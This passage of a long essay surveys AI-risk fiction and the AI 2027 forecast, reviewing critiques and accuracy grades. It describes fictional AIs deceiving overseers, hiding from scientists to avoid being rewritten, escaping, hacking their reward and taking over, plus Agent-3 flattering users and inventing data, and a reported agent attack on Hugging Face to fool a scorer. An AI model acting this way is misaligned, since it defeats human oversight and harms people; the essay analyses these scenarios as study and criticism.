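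They seem to be talking about different conclusions. A slow takeover by several AIs would be just as deadly, so Yudkowsky can say that the danger doesn't depend on speed. But the book also claims that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe, and that claim does depend on how much people can learn beforehand. The scaling law therefore matters to the book's argument, even if the story could end the same way without it.

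Other reviewers focused less on how Sable wins than on why the book needed a story at all. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but "not well developed", and notes that every chapter opens with a "Just So Story". Transformer's *Book Review* says the book is not the masterpiece its reviewer had hoped might change policy. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the Sable chapters a "sci-fi parable" describing one possible scenario, which is roughly how their authors meant them to be read.

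Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made the harshest version of this complaint. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the matter, since, as they say at the start, their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They say the book offers parables in place of evidence. In the chapter on why AIs would end up with alien goals, they found about 800 words of dialogue about two alien creatures watching the Earth, more than 1,400 words about an invented chatbot called Mink, and almost no research on real systems. They conclude that the method is closer to theology than to science, because it describes ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and makes no prediction that anyone could test on existing AI.

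Barnett and colleagues looked at the website's list of real incidents, which includes models that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that flattered its users far too much. They reply that cheating and flattery are human failings, so these cases are evidence against the idea of alien goals. Under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called this a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous enough. Another argued that some behaviors won't appear until systems are very capable, so it makes little sense to demand examples now. A third, who had heard both authors on podcasts but hadn't read the book, still wanted more evidence from them.

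Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that the arguments in Part I are enough to make their case, whatever one thinks of the Sable story. That is a fair defence of the story, which they offered as an illustration, but it doesn't cover the parables, because the chapter that Barnett and colleagues complain about is in Part I.

The Hugging Face attack came eight months after the essay and partly supports each side. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, among the most plausible future risks. If the investigators are right about the agents' motive, the attack was a case of reward hacking. But it led hundreds of agents to break into another company together, which resembles the early part of the Sable story more than the phrase "reward hacking" suggests.

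In the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) notes that Malthus predicted a population disaster that didn't happen, and that Yudkowsky himself once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that readers have every incentive not to believe him. The 2010 date shows how a precise detail can damage a writer's credibility. Had Yudkowsky left it out, nobody could have checked the claim, so nobody would be quoting it against him.

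The same trade-off affects the disclaimers. If a virologist shows that Sable's disease couldn't work, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Sable would have used something else, and that they never promised the details were right. Each such answer may be fair, but a reader who gets one for every step has nothing left to check. The hundred stories Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for wouldn't fully solve this, because they would have written them all from the same assumptions. They come close to naming those assumptions on the website, where they invite unpersuaded readers to write their own story. In their experience, the optimistic stories make the AI either too easy to align or too weak. So all hundred of their own stories would presumably include a misaligned AI with a large advantage in power, and a sceptic who rejects either assumption can reject every story.

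### Back to the ports

Before adding any detail, the author with the food-supply plot can list what the story can't do without. Perhaps the AI must want control of the grain, and the port authority must have let it schedule the ships because it does that very well. Those two points need careful scenes, since the ending depends on them. The lawyer, the minister and the dockers are replaceable. To check, she can cross out each one in turn and see whether the ending still follows.

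She could keep the minister but have the blackmail fail, since readers roll their eyes when it works in the draft. In the revision, he goes straight to the police, who arrest a man who thought he was working for a hedge fund. The port authority orders a review of its software. A manager reads the first page, looks at the 41 ships waiting outside the harbor, and asks the reviewers to come back after the harvest. The AI's plan for the grain succeeds anyway. Readers who expected the blackmail to fail were right, and they now see that the AI didn't need it. The failed attempt still puts the AI at risk, because someone will read the rest of the review in the autumn.

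This version adds an event to the draft, which makes the whole sequence less probable. But readers learn something about the other routes, which they never did from the successful blackmail. It also includes no working method for anything dangerous. The author doesn't have to explain how the AI found the minister's secret, and she shouldn't print such a method even if a friend in the police supplies one.

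She may still worry that readers will take the harbor for her prediction. She can explain in an afterword that it isn't, but she should be more specific than "this is only one possibility", which doesn't commit her to any claim. She could write that she would change her mind about the ending if port authorities proved willing to switch off good scheduling software during a harvest. She might also print the best objections beside the story. The page that accompanies the Sable video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to several critiques of the book, including the one that compares it to theology.

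## Novels and short stories that tried to be accurate

Yudkowsky and Soares could surround the Sable story with direct argument, which most fiction writers can't do. Iceman, Max Harms and Gwern Branwen knew the AI risk argument well and tried to convey it in stories that could stand alone. Their four works came out between 2012 and 2025. The first appeared about ten years before ChatGPT, so readers can now compare its fictional AI with real ones.

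### *Friendship is Optimal*

Iceman posted the *My Little Pony* fan fiction *Friendship Is Optimal* in late 2012, partly to draw attention to AI research and safety, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes. In the story, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online pony game. Hanna, who runs the studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts, builds Celest-A.I., an AI in the form of Princess Celestia, to manage the game. She gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Hanna has reason to be careful, because the AI in her previous game showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio switched it off.

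So she adds restrictions, and Celest-A.I. obeys them to the letter. Celest-A.I. may not upload anyone, which means moving the mind into the game and destroying the body, unless the person consents. But a spoken yes counts whatever state the speaker is in, so she gets a reluctant man called Lars drunk. She may not coerce people, but her program's definition of coercion doesn't cover arranging events until they give in. She has to look after humans, but she can use anything that fails her definition of a human as raw material for more computers. The last man on Earth never agrees to upload. Soon after he dies, she takes the planet apart and moves on to other stars. One alien species happens to fit her definition of a human, and she uses the others as raw material.

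Hanna got nearly everything right, which makes the story harder to dismiss than the paperclip maximiser. Iceman later joked, in the comments on Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, that Celest-A.I. was more likely than any paperclip machine because more people would try to build her. This is a good point, since a company might want an AI that satisfies its customers but would have no use for a planet of paperclips.

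Readers see Celest-A.I.'s intelligence mostly through the people she is handling. After a miserable first month as a pony, Lars learns that she could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it. He asks why she didn't arrange for him to come to want this himself, and she stares at him until he realises that she has. The author had to devise only one plan for this scene and could keep it hidden until it had worked.

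The story makes some concessions to drama. AI research in its world is about thirty years ahead of ours, and the plot occasionally relies on implausible microscopic robots. The bigger concession is that life in the game is lovely. TV Tropes reports that some readers had to be told they were reading cosmic horror and not a daydream. One commenter on Gwern's story said, "I could live with CelestAI." Another, in a forum thread also called *Friendship is Optimal*, thought humanity had been "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with what most attempts to build such a mind would produce. These reactions fit the plot, in which most of the humans do end up satisfied. A writer who wants the same premise to frighten people could set part of the story on the planet of an alien species that doesn't meet CelestAI's definition of human.

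### *Crystal Society*

The narrator of Harms's 2016 novel is Face, an AI who shares a robot called Socrates with several other minds. Her goal is to understand humans and be adored by all of them. Among her siblings, Wiki wants knowledge, Safety wants to protect them all, and Growth wants more skill and power. The minds trade in a currency called strength, which they earn by helping one another and can spend on taking control of the body or forcing a sibling to sleep for a while.

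In *Crystal Society*, the scientists in charge of Socrates meant to build one mind. The sibling minds hide that there are several of them, because they expect the scientists to rewrite them if they find out. Bostrom argued in the abstract that an agent would protect its goals, and the novel shows this from the agent's point of view. Readers also learn what Face is thinking while the robot says something agreeable, a contrast that a neuroscientist particularly liked in a Goodreads review.

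Harms wrote a committee of narrow minds whose bargaining an ordinary reader can follow, so he didn't have to depict a single superior thinker. One reader gave up 17% of the way through, complaining that a mind made of smaller minds avoids the question of how any of them works. The complaint is fair, though it is hard to see what else a novelist could do when nobody knows the answer. A more enthusiastic reader thought that most science fiction makes AIs either too human or too incomprehensible, and that Harms had found a way between the two.

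The technology is the least accurate part. Socrates runs on a crystal computer that seems too advanced for humans to have made, and there are aliens in orbit, so Harms doesn't have to explain how AI research could have produced the intelligence. A generally admiring reviewer thought the AI contacted the outside world too easily, and that the scientists, who should have noticed, seemed to be "acting like idiots just for the sake of the plot". Another reader, perhaps discussing the same episode, complained that Harms spends scores of pages on getting past a firewall. This reader would have preferred "they hacked the firewall", especially since the technical details contradicted each other. Several people liked the first half, with its internal politics, much better than the second, which has more action.

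Face's goal of being adored by everyone has held up better than her hardware. The goal was a novelist's idea in 2016, but some real chatbots have since learned to flatter their users.

### *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*

Gwern's 2022 short story describes a very fast AI takeover that relies, as far as possible, on known kinds of neural network. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook reruns his experiment, HQU, because a reviewer wants error bars, and then goes out to the bars. HQU evolves small AI programs and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward on a vast range of games, predictions and web tasks. The story's headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", and humanity has lost well before the end of the first month.

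The AI's goal comes out of its training, in steps that a reader can follow:

1. In the middle of the night, HQU forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and notices that its reward is just another piece of software.
2. It reads a scrap of web text about Clippy, an evil AI that turns on its makers in order to produce paperclips. (Censors had removed politically sensitive terms from the data, but "paperclip" wasn't on their list.)
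3. Much of HQU's training consists of predicting text, so it is good at playing a part. It gives a probability of 0.001% to the idea that it is Clippy.
4. It imagines Clippy seizing the computers, setting its own reward as high as possible, and taking over the world so that nobody can ever interfere. The predicted reward is larger than anything it has received before.
5. With so much at stake, even a tiny chance of being Clippy begins to shift its choices toward what Clippy would do. HQU treats each shift as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability climbs.

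HQU understands perfectly well that its makers would call this cheating. "HQU is not stupid—HQU just doesn't care."

Greater intelligence in this story mostly improves the AI's odds of winning. Each tenfold increase in computing power for planning might raise a 50% chance to about 75%, and the AI acquires a lot of computing power. It still makes mistakes. After escaping, it can't tell whether anyone has noticed. Hiding for years would be the safest plan if nobody has, but fatal if somebody has. It assumes that whoever trained it must have kept careful records, so it decides to hurry. In fact the researcher is asleep, and the AI has taken a needless risk by overestimating people, which is the opposite of the mistake that usually defeats fictional AIs.

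The story depicts institutions just as carefully. An international agreement requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, a measure of total computation. HQU's run is smaller, so the researcher avoids a month's notice and an ethics board. The limit also ignores the computing that went into the data and tools HQU builds on. Elsewhere, competent people at a national laboratory have cautiously built a much larger AI, with a good reason for each safeguard. It consists of many parts, each less capable than a human, that may communicate only in language people can read and audit. This design makes it slow to understand the attack. When it tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys", they worry about a false alarm and start a second run to check.

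Gwern also anticipates the objection that a program can't really want anything. Late in the story, the narrator agrees that the AI only fake-plans, fake-learns and fake-thinks, but adds, "(The deaths, however, are real.)"

The story assumes more technical progress than *Clippy²*, a forum post about it, suggests. The post says the story requires no software that people have yet to invent and no computing power beyond what they already have, but HQU runs on chips several generations newer than those of 2022. HQU can also learn continually, updating itself from experience without forgetting what it knew, and the narrator mentions in passing that researchers have solved this problem. The plot also depends on luck. HQU is a small model that makes a discovery researchers expected only from models at least a hundred times larger than the biggest of the day, and serious security flaws turn up when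 the AI needs them.

One version of the story links a great many phrases to research papers, and readers argued about whether the links made it more accurate or only made it look more accurate. One reader who knew most of the cited ideas had read the opening several times and still couldn't work out how HQU was built. Another followed a link about the game-playing program MuZero and said it didn't support the claim, because MuZero's developers had written its search procedure by hand. A third disagreed with that reading of the research. Someone else called the links a Gish gallop, the tactic of burying an opponent under more arguments than anyone has time to answer. Defenders replied that a single argument with a source for each step is not a Gish gallop.

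The most revealing comment came from an admirer who felt overwhelmed by the number of links, experienced "mild existential terror" and was impressed that every one supported the story. Perhaps this person did check them all, but most readers won't, and for them the links add atmosphere. Rob Bensinger thought the Gish gallop charge unfair, but said he would have respected a critic who opened the first three references, said what was wrong with each, and concluded that plain technobabble would have been more honest. An author who uses sources this way can test a draft similarly by asking a specialist to check three links at random.

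### *Red Heart*

Harms returned to the subject in 2025 with *Red Heart*, a spy thriller. According to the summary on Corrections Bookstore's page for the book, Chen Bai, an AI alignment expert, goes to work at a secret Chinese laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou and passes its research to the CIA. At the laboratory he meets Yunna, the first AI with general intelligence.

Yunna's makers have tried to make her corrigible, meaning willing to let the person in charge understand and change her. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* recounts a scene in which the main character says something embarrassing to Yunna and asks her not to tell her boss. She replies that she will tell him, and will also report the attempt to keep it secret. The scene is brief and no one gets hurt, but a reader can tell at once that Yunna isn't a person. The scene also makes obedience feel slightly sinister, which an essay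 on corrigibility would struggle to do.

If an AI reliably obeys, whom it obeys matters a great deal. Bayesian Investor's *Red Heart* (2025), a blog review, found the novel's treatment of this question frustratingly brief. The plot implies, with little argument, that humanity may have to give up on letting many people influence the leading AI.

The same reviewer considers *Red Heart* more realistic than *Crystal Society*. The Chinese laboratory is ahead because it has worked unusually hard at many small efficiencies, which is roughly what people said about the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. For full realism, the laboratory would also need an advance such as continual learning, which Gwern's narrator takes for granted. The reviewer mainly complains about pace. Characters say that Yunna is improving rapidly, but she almost never surprises her trainers by doing something that used to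 be too hard for her, so the urgency has to come from dialogue. The reviewer adds that realistic evidence of progress might be too subtle for a novel, and that invented breakthroughs would have been worse. A writer could perhaps show her progress through a small repeated task, such as a crossword that Yunna half finishes in March and finds tedious in June.

Informed readers disagree about whether the AI's obedience is plausible. In advance praise on NetGalley, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind commends the book's "grounded and realistic treatment" of corrigibility, though publishers print only favourable comments. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* is full of praise for the novel but calls corrigibility hard to believe, because nobody knows how to instil any specific value in an AI and this one seems no easier than the rest. Harms, who now works at the Machine Intelligence Research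 Institute, has proposed corrigibility as the only goal that developers should aim for. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, he acknowledged that essentially no experiments on the idea had followed.

Harms is unusually frank about how fiction can give readers false beliefs. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, an essay published under his pen name, Raelifin, for the book's release, he admits that he once told an important stranger at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World. He had picked this up from a science-fiction novel and forgotten where it came from. His remedy is for authors to flag any point they are unsure of and let readers think about it before the plot settles it.

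### Which premises have aged

When Harms began writing about AI, an ordinary conversation with a computer was science fiction. He now complains that almost no stories are grounded in the AI that exists, and that in most of the recent ones the AI behaves like a "weird human".

A blog post from November 2023, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, made a stronger complaint about the older stories. In them, an AI has a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and does whatever scores highest. The post objects: "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" It argues that nobody gave AlphaGo or the GPT models a goal in a sentence and watched them reason their way to world domination, and that none of these systems is an agent. The claim about agents looks much weaker now, since hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face in 2026, but the rest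 holds up well. Those agents were interested in the scorer, though nobody had written that interest into them the way Hanna writes friendship and ponies into her AI. HQU is a better guide to where it came from.

Writers also disagree about whether stories of badly worded wishes are still useful. In the comments on *AI Fables*, someone who had once written about such wishes called them a "mindsink". The commenter argued that in these stories people can give a superintelligence a particular goal and only need to choose the right one, whereas with deep learning nobody knows how to make a goal last as the system gets smarter. Another commenter replied that people may yet learn how, and that the wording will matter when they do. AISafety.info mentions a different objection, that language models appear to understand what people mean and so may be less likely to take a wish literally. Specialists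 still disagree about that. HQU is an example of one possible answer, since it understands its makers' intentions and ignores them.

| Story | Where the AI's goal comes from | What real AI has caught up with | What is still invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) | Its maker writes it in | Conversation with a machine | A one-sentence goal that the AI pursues exactly, and uploading |
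| *Crystal Society* (2016) | The author gives each mind one goal | Conversation, and an AI that courts approval | The crystal computer and the society of minds |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) | Training for reward, and a story the AI has read | Agents that work on live websites and try to fool a scorer | A small experiment that overtakes the world in a week |
| *Red Heart* (2025) | Researchers try to instil obedience | Large savings from many small efficiencies | An AI that is reliably obedient |

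None of the four reached an audience close to a film's. *Crystal Society* has 815 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 4.1 out of 5, and 84 written reviews. *Red Heart* had one review there when *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* appeared. Gwern's story drew 121 comments on LessWrong, a forum full of people who already worry about AI. *Friendship is Optimal* inspired other writers to set stories in the same world, and at least five of those have their own pages on TV Tropes. These figures don't show how many readers came from outside the field, and many of the reviewers plainly didn't. *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026), published by the general-interest site Mental Floss, includes Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, but none of these four.

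A small readership can still matter if it includes the right people. Harms says that several people who work on AI safety credit *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risk. But he knows about them because they wrote to him, and he can't know how many other readers were unconvinced.

### A call for AI fables

Novels take years to write, so some people have asked for shorter stories. *AI Fables*, a forum post from 2023, called for stories that someone could read aloud "around a fire on a winter's night", each with one brief lesson about AI. Its writer wanted the stories to give people the ideas they need to reach their own conclusions, because promoting conclusions such as "alignment research is great" seemed too close to propaganda. Suggested ideas included instrumental convergence, the opacity of neural networks, arms races that nobody wants, and the risk of wrongly granting rights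 to an AI, which could make it harder to control.

The writer especially wanted a fable about inner misalignment, in which people reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else that happened to go along with it. Stories about genies and golems already cover outer misalignment, in which people ask for the wrong thing, as King Midas does.

Most of the replies offered existing work, and much of it wasn't short. One person had written *Virtua*, a novel about a psychologist who joins a Berlin technology company racing to build the first general AI. Another listed nine of their own stories, including one about a threat that grows exponentially and one in which somebody prevents one catastrophe by causing another. Damon Sasi, who had helped develop the idea, was thinking of running a competition.

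The best fable in the thread is a scene from *Soul Bound*, a novel then being serialised online. A man called Wellington shows a singer, Kafana, three genies, and she wishes for a tasty sausage. Tom, the weakest, gives her one on a plate. Dick, who is stronger and malicious, makes it appear through her head. After several more disasters, she tells Dick to read her mind and do what she would approve of if she understood all the effects, and this works.

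The third genie, Harry, is helpful and even more powerful, but he grants only one wish, for the whole future of humanity, and nobody can stop him afterwards. When Kafana asks for the most happiness possible, she sees crowded cages of people on drugs. When she asks for freedom, she sees wars. When she asks for meaningful lives full of fun, she sees humans spread across the stars, wiping out aliens to make room for more orchestras. Wellington then tells little Tom to grow until he is as powerful as Harry, and Tom does.

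The conversation about sausages uses three genies to illustrate different AI risks. Dick alone would make a poor fable because he is malicious, so the listener can blame him for everything. Harry does his best, so any fault lies in what Kafana asked for. Tom's growth spurt introduces the intelligence explosion without mentioning computers. But all three genies start from the wish, so the scene doesn't address inner misalignment.

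An invented fable could cover it like this. A widow raises a young giant, and every evening she praises him for bringing her sheep home. Hers is the only house in the valley with a lamp in the window, and the giant comes to love bringing sheep to the lamp. For years it makes no difference. Then she sells the lamp to a neighbour, and that night the giant drives the whole flock to the neighbour's door. He knows whose sheep they are and where she lives. When she runs over to put out the lamp, he gently lifts her aside.

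The widow praised him for the right thing, so listeners can't blame her as they blame Midas. They may still object, sensibly, that she should have moved the lamp once while he was small, to see what he would do. A longer version could have her try it with a candle, which the giant ignores.

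## Writing a scenario as a forecast

The story of the widow and her giant is set in no particular year, so nobody can later say it turned out wrong. People who write scenario forecasts give up that protection by putting dates on events.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) appeared on its own website in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he feared that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun (jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*), he said that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, and that it is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He described *AI 2027* as his best attempt to guess what would happen.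 He agreed that it also entertains and frightens people, but said that this wasn't the aim.

That distinction depends on an author's intent, which readers can't see, but they can look at how the author worked and whether the guesses came true.

### From a workshop to a website

Kokotajlo started writing scenarios at an online workshop that AI Impacts ran on 25 and 26 June 2021. He told Sun that it took place in 2019, but his announcement of it, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), is dated 15 June 2021. The participants, who didn't need literary talent, wrote short histories of the future and picked out the implausible parts of one another's. One of Kokotajlo's sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Then they revised and repeated the process. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), one purpose of such exercises is to check that abstract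 views about AI, including theories of how it might cause extinction, have a plausible concrete version.

The participants understood the task in two ways. Some invented a character and described her day, for example a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. Others, including Kokotajlo, wrote a timeline that began in the present. In *What 2026 looks like*, the post that grew out of his timeline, he wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. His standard was that he knew of no equally detailed story that he found clearly more plausible, and he didn't claim that the result was likely.

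The post made his reputation. The *AI 2027* team credits him with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason in writing before answering, developers would spend more computing power on each answer, governments would restrict AI chip exports, and some training runs would cost $100 million. The team also says he got many things wrong. Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could have done as well but were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

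He also found that going year by year made him think of things he would otherwise have missed. He realised that once millions of people were talking to chatbots, they would ask about the chatbots' feelings. Companies might then train the chatbots to give dull official answers, and customers would complain that the chatbots had no personality.

Kokotajlo planned to continue the 2021 story until it reached extinction or utopia, but he stopped at 2026. He later founded the AI Futures Project to produce what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls "the promised sequel".

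### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the 2021 post took him two months of half-time work, while *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. The team included Eli Lifland, who ranks first in the all-time standings of a RAND forecasting contest. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

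When the story reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team stopped to play war games, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. They ran about 25 in all. In one game, somebody proposed using very capable AIs to invent a working lie detector. This made a treaty between the United States and China much easier to trust, because each side could ask the other's leaders every day whether they were cheating. But the president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty. Many failed, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before. The team considered turning one game directly into the scenario, but decided to use the games only for ideas.

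More than 100 people commented on drafts, most of them in a single round at the end of December 2024. They included dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. According to the site, the fun parts are his and the boring parts are the rest of the team's. Kokotajlo says the rewriting didn't change what happens.

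The team finished the grim ending first. They then wrote a second, more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

### The plot

A fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI projects into one, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes software better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research gets only about four times faster, because programming is not the only bottleneck.

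Agent-3's training rewards work that impresses people, so it learns to flatter its users, hide failures and sometimes invent data. With more training it does this less often, but its makers can't tell whether it has become more truthful or just harder to catch. The next model, Agent-4, turns out to be working against the company. The news leaks, and a committee of ten votes on whether to slow down.

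In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace and design a joint successor, which secretly serves the AIs. People become extremely rich for a while, and then the successor kills them with an engineered disease. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model it understands better and uses it to build a superintelligence that does what it should. America largely runs the world, and people settle the solar system.

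The scenario does well on the questions for judging films. The AI gets its goals from training, people get in its way, and people trying to stay ahead of a rival give it most of its power. Companies and governments get far more space than in any of the six film cases. But the scenario has hardly any individual people in it. The main characters are two countries, two companies and a series of numbered AIs.

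### The likeliest path and a typical one

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague scenario is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue about, even if a particular one is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but he still expected broad similarities between the story and real events.

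A second problem comes from how the team picked events. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads. But that sequence has only about a 0.6% chance, and a typical run includes four tails. Similarly, an author who always picks the most likely next event will write a story with fewer surprises than real history, even if she gets every probability right.

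The AI Futures Project came close to saying this in a post about the first weeks after publication. It was replying to a reader named Yitzi, who had written an alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team said that such events might each have about a 30% chance. Because each is less likely than not, the story omits it. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one of three happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Since most shocks of this kind would slow AI down, omitting them all makes AI progress in the story too fast.

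AI 2027 takes its title from the year that, when the scenario came out, the team thought was the single most likely one for AI to match people at nearly everything. Their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, so he thought it about as likely to arrive after 2030 as before. The team added a note about this to the site in November 2025, after many people had read the title as a prediction.

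A writer who wants a typical history can roll dice. For an event with a 30% chance, she rolls a ten-sided die and includes the event on a one, two or three. The result is no longer her best guess, so she should write two or three versions. They will probably look more like real history than *AI 2027* does. One might include a bank failure and another an election upset, each unrelated to AI but still changing the plot.

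### The grades so far

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving compared with their story. A score of 100% means that things happen on schedule, and 50% means that they take twice as long. The overall score was about 65%. They averaged the scores by category so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

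| Subject | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China begins to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

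Some of the grades depend heavily on the measure used. The team had published a graph predicting how long a programming task AIs would be able to complete, but its curve contained an error. Real progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a curve that the team's model actually produced. Progress on another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored just 17%. A member of the team explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in the first place.

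They also marked some easy predictions as correct. For example, the story describes companies training a model to follow a written list of principles, which the authors admit was already happening when they published the story.

By August 2026 the grade had improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo's own section put the figure at about 75%. At that speed, AI would take over programming at the leading company around mid-2027. However, the three had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among their worst, and that change may account for some of the improvement.

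All of these grades concern pace, so they don't show whether AI would take over. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends. From 2027 the story depends on AIs speeding up the research that produces better AIs, and on what goals those AIs turn out to have. Kokotajlo told Sun, in another context, that two scenarios may agree for three years before one has an intelligence explosion and the other has a gradual change in the economy. If so, good marks for the first three years can't show which is right. Someone who expected AI companies to make a lot of money and nothing worse to happen could have matched the revenue prediction too.

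A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong complained that the story's claims about alignment are still impossible to grade, since nobody can mark "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. Something has since gone wrong with the attack on Hugging Face, which supports the story's view that training can make AIs care about looking successful, if the investigators read the agents' motives correctly. The attack also came half a year before OpenBrain's safety team discovers, in the story, that Agent-2 could probably survive on its own if it escaped. But agents that want to fool a scorer are still a long way from AIs that secretly design a successor to rule the world.

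The team tried to get around the drawbacks of grading its own forecasts by making bets. Jan Kulveit, whose account of gradual disempowerment includes no rebellion, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Outside judges will decide in April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% confident of winning.

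### What the critics said

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, found the scenario a lot of work for something of little use to most people. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she accused the scenario's authors of sending mixed signals, because they advertised their forecasting records, research and charts but said when pressed that anything could happen. She thought this anchored readers to one course of events, and that mentioning the wide margin of error afterwards didn't undo it. She also couldn't tell which details the authors would stand behind.

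Kokotajlo answers the charge of false certainty by saying that he presents the story as one branch of a tree, and that most readers seem to understand this. He may be right, but he had no survey to support the claim, and the conjunction fallacy gives some reason to doubt it. The research behind the story was also weaker than it looked. One critic showed that the team's model of AI progress assumed such rapid acceleration that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. The team admitted that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty", but said they had relied more on a second model, which the problem affected much less. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast a year and a half later.

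Huang's larger objection was that the story makes the future seem like something that happens to people. She wanted it to point out the moments at which a company or a government could have changed course. A friend of hers who works on AI safety had found it depressing and discouraging. When she raised this with Kokotajlo online, he answered that recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who knew where things were heading by default. He also thought that there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public discussion was better than talking privately to a few powerful people. Huang wondered why the team couldn't have waited and published both together. The recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario.

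The story does contain one clear moment of choice, the committee's vote. Huang disliked that too. A six-to-four vote leads to extinction if it goes one way and to the stars if it goes the other, so the fate of the universe depends on one or two people whom nobody has heard of. This is a fair criticism of the politics, but the vote is the only scene in which a reader can imagine being in the room.

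Kokotajlo worries about a different way the story might help bring about the events it describes. AI companies could put it in their presentations to investors, or cite its Chinese spies as a reason to cut corners on safety. He said this keeps him up at night a bit. His defence is that the companies would find some excuse anyway, and that people in a bus heading for a cliff shouldn't keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate. He was much less worried that AIs might learn to misbehave by reading the story.

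Huang thought the story's politics were generally naive. The United States, China and the public each act almost as one person, and the economy adopts AI as soon as it is good enough, although real managers are slow and odd. She also asked why safety researchers would hand their research over to an AI they had good reason to distrust. The story's answer is that OpenBrain is racing China, its checks have found nothing conclusive, and its leaders put the burden of proof on anyone who objects. The authors had less to say about elections. Kokotajlo said they asked people in Washington who would win in 2028, nobody knew, and they picked JD Vance as a best guess. In an early draft, California passed a major AI safety bill. The real bill then failed, so the final version has no serious regulation.

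Max Harms, who wrote *Crystal Society*, listed similar doubts soon after publication. He mostly liked the scenario, but he expected a pack of competing companies instead of one clear leader. He didn't think China would "wake up" to a need to catch up, and he expected the public to care little about even very advanced models. The team answered the first point by saying that most industries have a leader, and that a lead of a few months would become huge during an intelligence explosion.

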